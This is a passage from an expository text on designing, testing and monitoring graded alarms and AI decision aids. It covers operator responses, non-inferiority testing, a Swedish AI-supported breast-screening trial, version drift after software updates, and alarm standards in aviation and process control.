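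The figure of 44 errors holds only if people are as accurate on the machine's doubtful cases as on the rest. With real images, the same fog or odd angle may make a picture hard for both the person and the machine. The aid is right about 71% of the time on the pictures it would pass to a person, so dividing the work helps only if people do better than that on those pictures. A designer can check this by giving operators a sample of the doubtful cases without the machine's opinion.

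The division also means that nobody checks the cases in which the machine is confident and wrong. These were rare in the dot task, about 18 in 1,000 pictures, because the aid's evidence always came from the distributions its designers had assumed. A detector used in snow for the first time may be confident in most cases, and the cases it then handles alone are the ones a person most needs to check.

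## Testing the display and watching it in use

A designer can calculate good thresholds, but the calculations rest on assumptions about operators that only a test with operators can check. The test needs cases whose true state the designer knows. Testing also has to continue after release, because the cases, the software and the operators' habits all change.

### Which alarms to compare

Many studies compare a likelihood alarm only with a low-threshold two-state alarm. But in the Berlin experiment by Zirk and colleagues, a two-state alarm with a higher threshold did better than both. A fair test therefore needs at least three alarms: the over-sensitive two-state alarm that operators usually have, a two-state alarm set at the best threshold for the site's costs and base rate, and the likelihood alarm. If the likelihood alarm beats only the over-sensitive one, moving a single threshold may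 do as much good as adding levels.

Clark, Peyton and Bustamante (2009), in *Differential Effects of Likelihood Alarm Technology and False-Alarm vs. Miss Prone Automation*, pointed out that earlier comparisons had used only systems prone to false alarms, where a likelihood alarm can help most. Clark, Ingebritsen and Bustamante (2010) therefore tested both kinds of alarm with systems prone to false alarms and with systems prone to misses.

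Every alarm in the test should use the same detector. The simplest way to ensure this is to record the detector's score for each case once and replay those scores through each alarm.

The response rate can rise because the mix of alarms has changed, even if people respond to each kind of alarm as before. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* (Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues, 2018) describes a hospital study in which 30 nurses and nursing assistants cared for mannequins while a patient monitor raised alarms. Those with the default settings responded to 69% of the alarms, and those with settings adjusted to the patient responded to 87%. But the adjusted monitor raised 11 alarms instead of 18, and none of the seven missing alarms needed action. If everyone in both groups had answered all eight alarms that needed action and 44% of the others, the response rates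 would have been 69% and 85%, so the removal of those seven alarms could account for nearly all of the improvement.

### What to measure

The designer should count misses and needless responses separately, because one is usually worse than the other, and then compute the joint sensitivity from both. The total response rate can fall even while people answer more of the true alerts, as it did in the experiment by Bustamante and Bliss, so it can't replace these measures. The test should also measure how long people take to respond and how well they do their other work, since a likelihood alarm may be worth having even if its only benefit is saving time.

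In that case the aim is to show that misses have not become much more common. Before the test, the designer chooses the largest acceptable increase, for instance 20%. The designer then accepts the new alarm only if the whole confidence interval for the increase lies below that limit. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. A result of "no significant difference" is much weaker evidence, because a small experiment can produce it even when misses have doubled.

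Ratings of trust and satisfaction are easy to collect, but they can't replace these measurements. In Du and colleagues' study, for example, the groups reported similar trust but behaved very differently. In the hospital study, average satisfaction was 4.3 out of 5 with the adjusted monitor and 2.5 with the default one, but nurses might well have preferred any monitor that sounded less often, including one that missed real emergencies.

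It is more useful to ask operators how many of 100 alerts at each level they think are true. Manzey and colleagues asked participants for such estimates after practice. Most were close to the real numbers, although people with the same alarm later responded to it differently. Better training or labels may help if operators' estimates are wrong, but more information about reliability probably won't help if the estimates are right and the decisions are still poor.

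### How failures show up in the records

The records should show each operator's responses at each level, separately for true and false alerts. Group averages can hide very different strategies, as they did in the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Most patterns also have a harmless explanation.

| Pattern in the records | Harmless explanation | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Operators treat warnings and alarms alike | Checks are so quick that every alert is worth one | They can't tell the levels apart or don't know what they mean |
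| Operators ignore nearly all warnings | The warnings are too rarely true to justify an interruption | They are overloaded or gave up after many false warnings |
| Operators act on nearly all false alarms | They have no other evidence | They have stopped using their own evidence |

The earlier cost rules help separate these explanations. If a warning is worth checking but operators ignore it, they need more time, a faster check or better training. If it isn't worth checking, the designer can remove that warning level.

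Obedience is harder to judge, because operators should accept weaker evidence after an alarm. The officer in the airport example condemns 2% of harmless bags under ordinary conditions. After an alarm that is true 85% of the time, an officer using the ideal criterion would condemn about 13% of them. If officers condemned 60% of the harmless bags that set off an alarm, they would be overruling good evidence of their own. The designer can confirm this by asking other officers to judge the same bags without the aid.

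However, only about ten of the 10,000 bags in that example cause a false alarm at the top level. If thirty officers each judge those ten bags, they make 300 decisions, but the result still depends on ten pictures, which may be unusual.

### What laboratory experiments leave out

In many experiments on likelihood alarms, events made up about a third of the cases. Events are often far rarer in real use, and testing at that rate takes a great many cases.

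| Base rate | Cases for 50 events on average | Cases for a 95% chance of at least 50 | Time for the average number, at one case every eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 167 | about 200 | 22 minutes |
| 1% | 5,000 | about 6,200 | 11 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 500,000 | about 620,000 | 46 days without a break |

Fifty events are also too few to estimate a miss rate precisely. If operators miss ten of them, the true miss rate could plausibly be anything from 11% to 33%. Showing that a new display halves a miss rate of 20% takes about 200 events with the old display and 200 with the new one.

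Designers can shorten the test by leaving out most cases in which the alarm stays silent. The airport aid gives 590 alerts in 10,000 bags. If the test keeps all of these and a random tenth of the silent bags, officers see about 1,500 bags. These still include the 95 threats that trigger an alert, and each level is correct as often as at the airport. But officers get an alert for more than a third of the bags instead of 6%, so the test can show how they treat an alert, but not how well they respond to one after a quiet hour.

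Most participants were also students, who lost points or a little money when they missed an event. Professionals know more about the process and are held responsible for their mistakes, so they may check more alerts or recognize false ones faster.

Sessions were also short. Manzey and colleagues' participants worked through two blocks of about 13 minutes each, and differences in how they responded to good and bad alarms were still growing in the second block. The alarms' reliability stayed fixed throughout, and participants had seen the exact figures. These experiments therefore could not test whether people notice when an alarm's reliability changes, which an operator who uses one for years has to do.

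### A risk score in Swedish breast screening

A trial in southwest Sweden avoided many of these limits. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women who came for breast screening to one of two reading procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammogram without AI, which is standard practice. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10.

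In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023), radiologists saw the risk score in their worklist and beside the images from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software could also mark suspicious areas, each with its own score from 1 to 98. Radiologists first read the images without these marks and then switched them on. A flag identified roughly the top 1% of examinations, and radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

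The next table covers the AI group among the first 80,000 women.

| Risk score | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | Examinations with a cancer found | Recalls with a cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, with flag | 490 | 189 (39%) | 136 | 28% | 72% |
| 10, without flag | 2,385 | 227 (10%) | 72 | 3% | 32% |
| 9 | 3,212 | 116 (3.6%) | 23 | 0.7% | 20% |
| 8 | 3,139 | 65 (2.1%) | 7 | 0.2% | 11% |
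| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 259 (0.9%) | 6 | 0.02% | 2% |

Radiologists found cancer in fewer than one in 100 of the women whose examinations scored 9 out of 10. A 9 sounds alarming, but the score shows where an examination ranks, not how likely cancer is. The software's makers had adjusted the scale so that each score would cover about a tenth of examinations. In Sweden the split was less even, with 21% of the examinations scoring 1 and 7% scoring 10.

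The radiologists treated the levels differently but did not always follow the flag, recalling only 39% of the flagged women. Recalling all of them would have added 301 recalls to the 861 in this group, an increase of about a third.

### What the trial found

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, report the screening results for all the women. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group. The AI group had almost the same number of false positives as the control group (772 and 765) and needed 44% fewer readings.

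These figures cannot show how many cancers the radiologists missed. For that, the researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group, or about 82 and 93 in all. The share of cancers detected at screening was therefore

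$$\frac{338}{338+82} = 80.5\% \quad\text{with AI, and}\quad \frac{262}{262+93} = 73.8\% \quad\text{without it}$$

The share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups.

The trial tested for non-inferiority, with a limit of 20% more interval cancers in the AI group. That group had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. This is good evidence that the large cut in reading did not cause many more missed cancers, but it does not establish that interval cancers became rarer.

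The rise in the detection rate also needs careful interpretation. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have put about the same number of cancers in each group, so many of the extra ones were probably cancers that would otherwise have stayed hidden for more than two years. Finding these early helps women whose cancers would have become dangerous but harms those who get treatment they never needed. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues found that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that the number of low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts was the same in both groups.

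The trial ran long enough to check whether radiologists got better at using the AI. Radiologists found 20% more cancers in the AI group than in the control group among the first 80,000 women and 29% more overall, which implies about 57% more among the remaining 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have become used to the AI and come to trust it more. Chance could also explain the change, because the 57% figure comes from only about 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group.

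### What the trial cannot show about the score

Lång and colleagues displayed the scores because they expected radiologists to apply a stricter standard to low-risk examinations, where most suspicious findings are harmless, and a looser one to high-risk examinations. The contingent criterion model makes the same prediction. The recall rates in the table fit this prediction, but they would differ between low-risk and high-risk examinations even if nobody had seen a score, because mammograms with high scores tend to look more suspicious.

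The AI group differed from the control group in several ways. Most examinations had one reader instead of two, the software marked suspicious areas, and radiologists had special instructions for flagged cases. Any of these differences could have produced the benefit. Isolating the effect of the score would require a third group with the same division of work and the same marks but with the scores hidden.

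Lång and colleagues also argue that the scores did not make radiologists follow the AI too readily, since false positives did not increase. But using one reader instead of two tends to reduce false positives, which could have offset an increase caused by the scores.

Other trials have hidden the AI's results. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, in which a high score sent an examination to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had found anything suspicious. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), replacing one of the two radiologists with AI in that trial raised cancer detection by 4%, compared with 29% in the trial that displayed scores. The two trials also used different software and divided the work differently, so the difference can't be attributed to the display. The 2026 review combines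 them with a third trial to get an average gain of 13%, but advises against using that figure because the trials were designed to answer different questions.

Sixteen radiologists, most of them experienced, did all of the reading at one centre, with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. They knew which group each examination belonged to because they could see whether it had a score. A hospital with less experienced readers would have to run its own test before letting one person read most examinations.

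### Following the alarm after release

After release, the operating organization should regularly recalculate the share of alerts at each level that are true. In the airport example, 58 of every 68 alarms are true, or 85%. Chance alone would rarely lower that to 48 of 68, or about 70%. A change in the share of true warnings would take longer to confirm, because only 37 in 522 are true.

The number of alerts at each level can reveal a problem before anyone knows the true outcomes. For example, the number of threats might double, or a worn sensor might raise every score by 0.3 standard deviations.

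| | Alarms per 10,000 bags | Warnings per 10,000 bags | Alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| As designed | 68 | 522 | 85% |
| Twice as many threats | 126 | 554 | 92% |
| Every score 0.3 standard deviations higher | 95 | 886 | 73% |

More threats mainly add alarms, while the sensor fault mainly adds warnings. Engineers can't confirm the cause from the counts alone, but they can use them to decide where to look first.

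A software update can change what a level means. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of Transpara on Norwegian data. The older version, which the Swedish trial used, gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening. The newer one gave it to 93.5%, so the share with lower scores fell from 12.9% to 6.5%. If both versions give the top score to equally many women, a lower score now means about half the risk it did before. Radiologists who learned the old meaning need the new figures on the day of the update.

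The Swedish researchers are storing the trial's mammograms so that they can run later versions of the system on them. They can then recalculate the levels quickly, but they cannot learn how radiologists would respond to the new scores. They may also count some of a new version's early detections as false positives if the cancers had not been diagnosed by the end of the trial's follow-up.

### When nobody checks the rest

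Records from daily use can be badly biased, because people usually learn the truth only about alerts that they followed up. Suppose the airport officer looks at the image of every bag with a warning, applies the ideal criterion and opens only the suspicious bags. Of the 522 bags, the officer opens 34 and finds threats in 30 of them. Judging from the records, 88% of warnings are true, when the real figure is 7%. The other seven threats get through and are never recorded.

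The organization can correct for this by checking a random sample of the alerts that operators dismissed. If the officer opens a random fifth of the other 488 bags, each threat found there counts as five in the calculation. The organization should also sample cases where the alarm stayed silent, because an alarm that has become less sensitive misses more events, but its alerts may look as reliable as ever.

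American air traffic control has a check of this kind. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin (2025), in *Signal Design Handbook*, explain that facilities can silence the alert for converging aircraft in areas where it would usually be a nuisance. Reviewers then examine 20% of the aircraft pairs that would have set it off, and the exemption ends if they find that an alert would have been appropriate. Reviewers have a one-in-five chance of seeing a single wrongly silenced alert, and an 89% chance of seeing at least one if there are ten.

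Screening programmes can instead wait for cancer registries to report later diagnoses, as the Swedish trial did. This finds cancers at every score, including those in women who were not recalled. But it takes two years, and by then the hospital may have replaced the software.

The organization also has to define what counts as a true alert. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin cite a study of centres that control aircraft between airports, in which 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude alerts needed no action from the controller. Many of these alerts were technically correct, but the controller may already have solved the problem, or the aircraft may have been about to turn or level off as planned. An action can also prevent the predicted event and make a true alarm look false. The log should therefore record what the operator did before and after the alert.

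Much of this information may already exist. Control systems in process plants log when operators acknowledge or silence alarms and when they change a setting, but Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, note that companies rarely analyse these logs. In their study, 92 people operated a simulated formaldehyde plant, and some of the logged behaviour helped predict whether a person would handle an alarm correctly. Most participants were students, so a real plant would have to repeat the analysis with its own operators.

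### What standards ask for

Some current guidance encourages designers to show a machine's confidence but does not require it. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin wrote their handbook with funding from the US Federal Aviation Administration, though it does not represent the agency's official views. They suggest that a signal could show how likely the hazard is, and they recommend graded alerts to reduce the harm from nuisance alarms. They report that air traffic control does not yet use graded alerts.

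The Conflict Probe, which warns air traffic controllers of aircraft on converging paths, uses likelihood to decide when to sound. It alerts controllers 20 minutes ahead if a conflict is certain and gives less warning the less likely the conflict is, down to a minimum of ten minutes. This reduces false alerts but mixes likelihood with urgency, since controllers have the least time to respond to the least likely conflicts.

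Staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can judge nuclear control rooms against the agency's *Human-System Interface Design Review Guidelines* (2020). The guidelines cover the choice of alarm conditions and thresholds, the display of alarms and people's interaction with automation. Each criterion is "not a requirement", and reviewers may accept a design that departs from it.

The industrial alarm standard ISA-18.2 describes a ten-stage life cycle, from a written alarm philosophy to regular audits. The stages include monitoring and management of change, though none is specifically about confidence. A plant that follows the standard can therefore use its existing procedures to recalculate how often alarms at each level are true, and to repeat the calculation after a software update.
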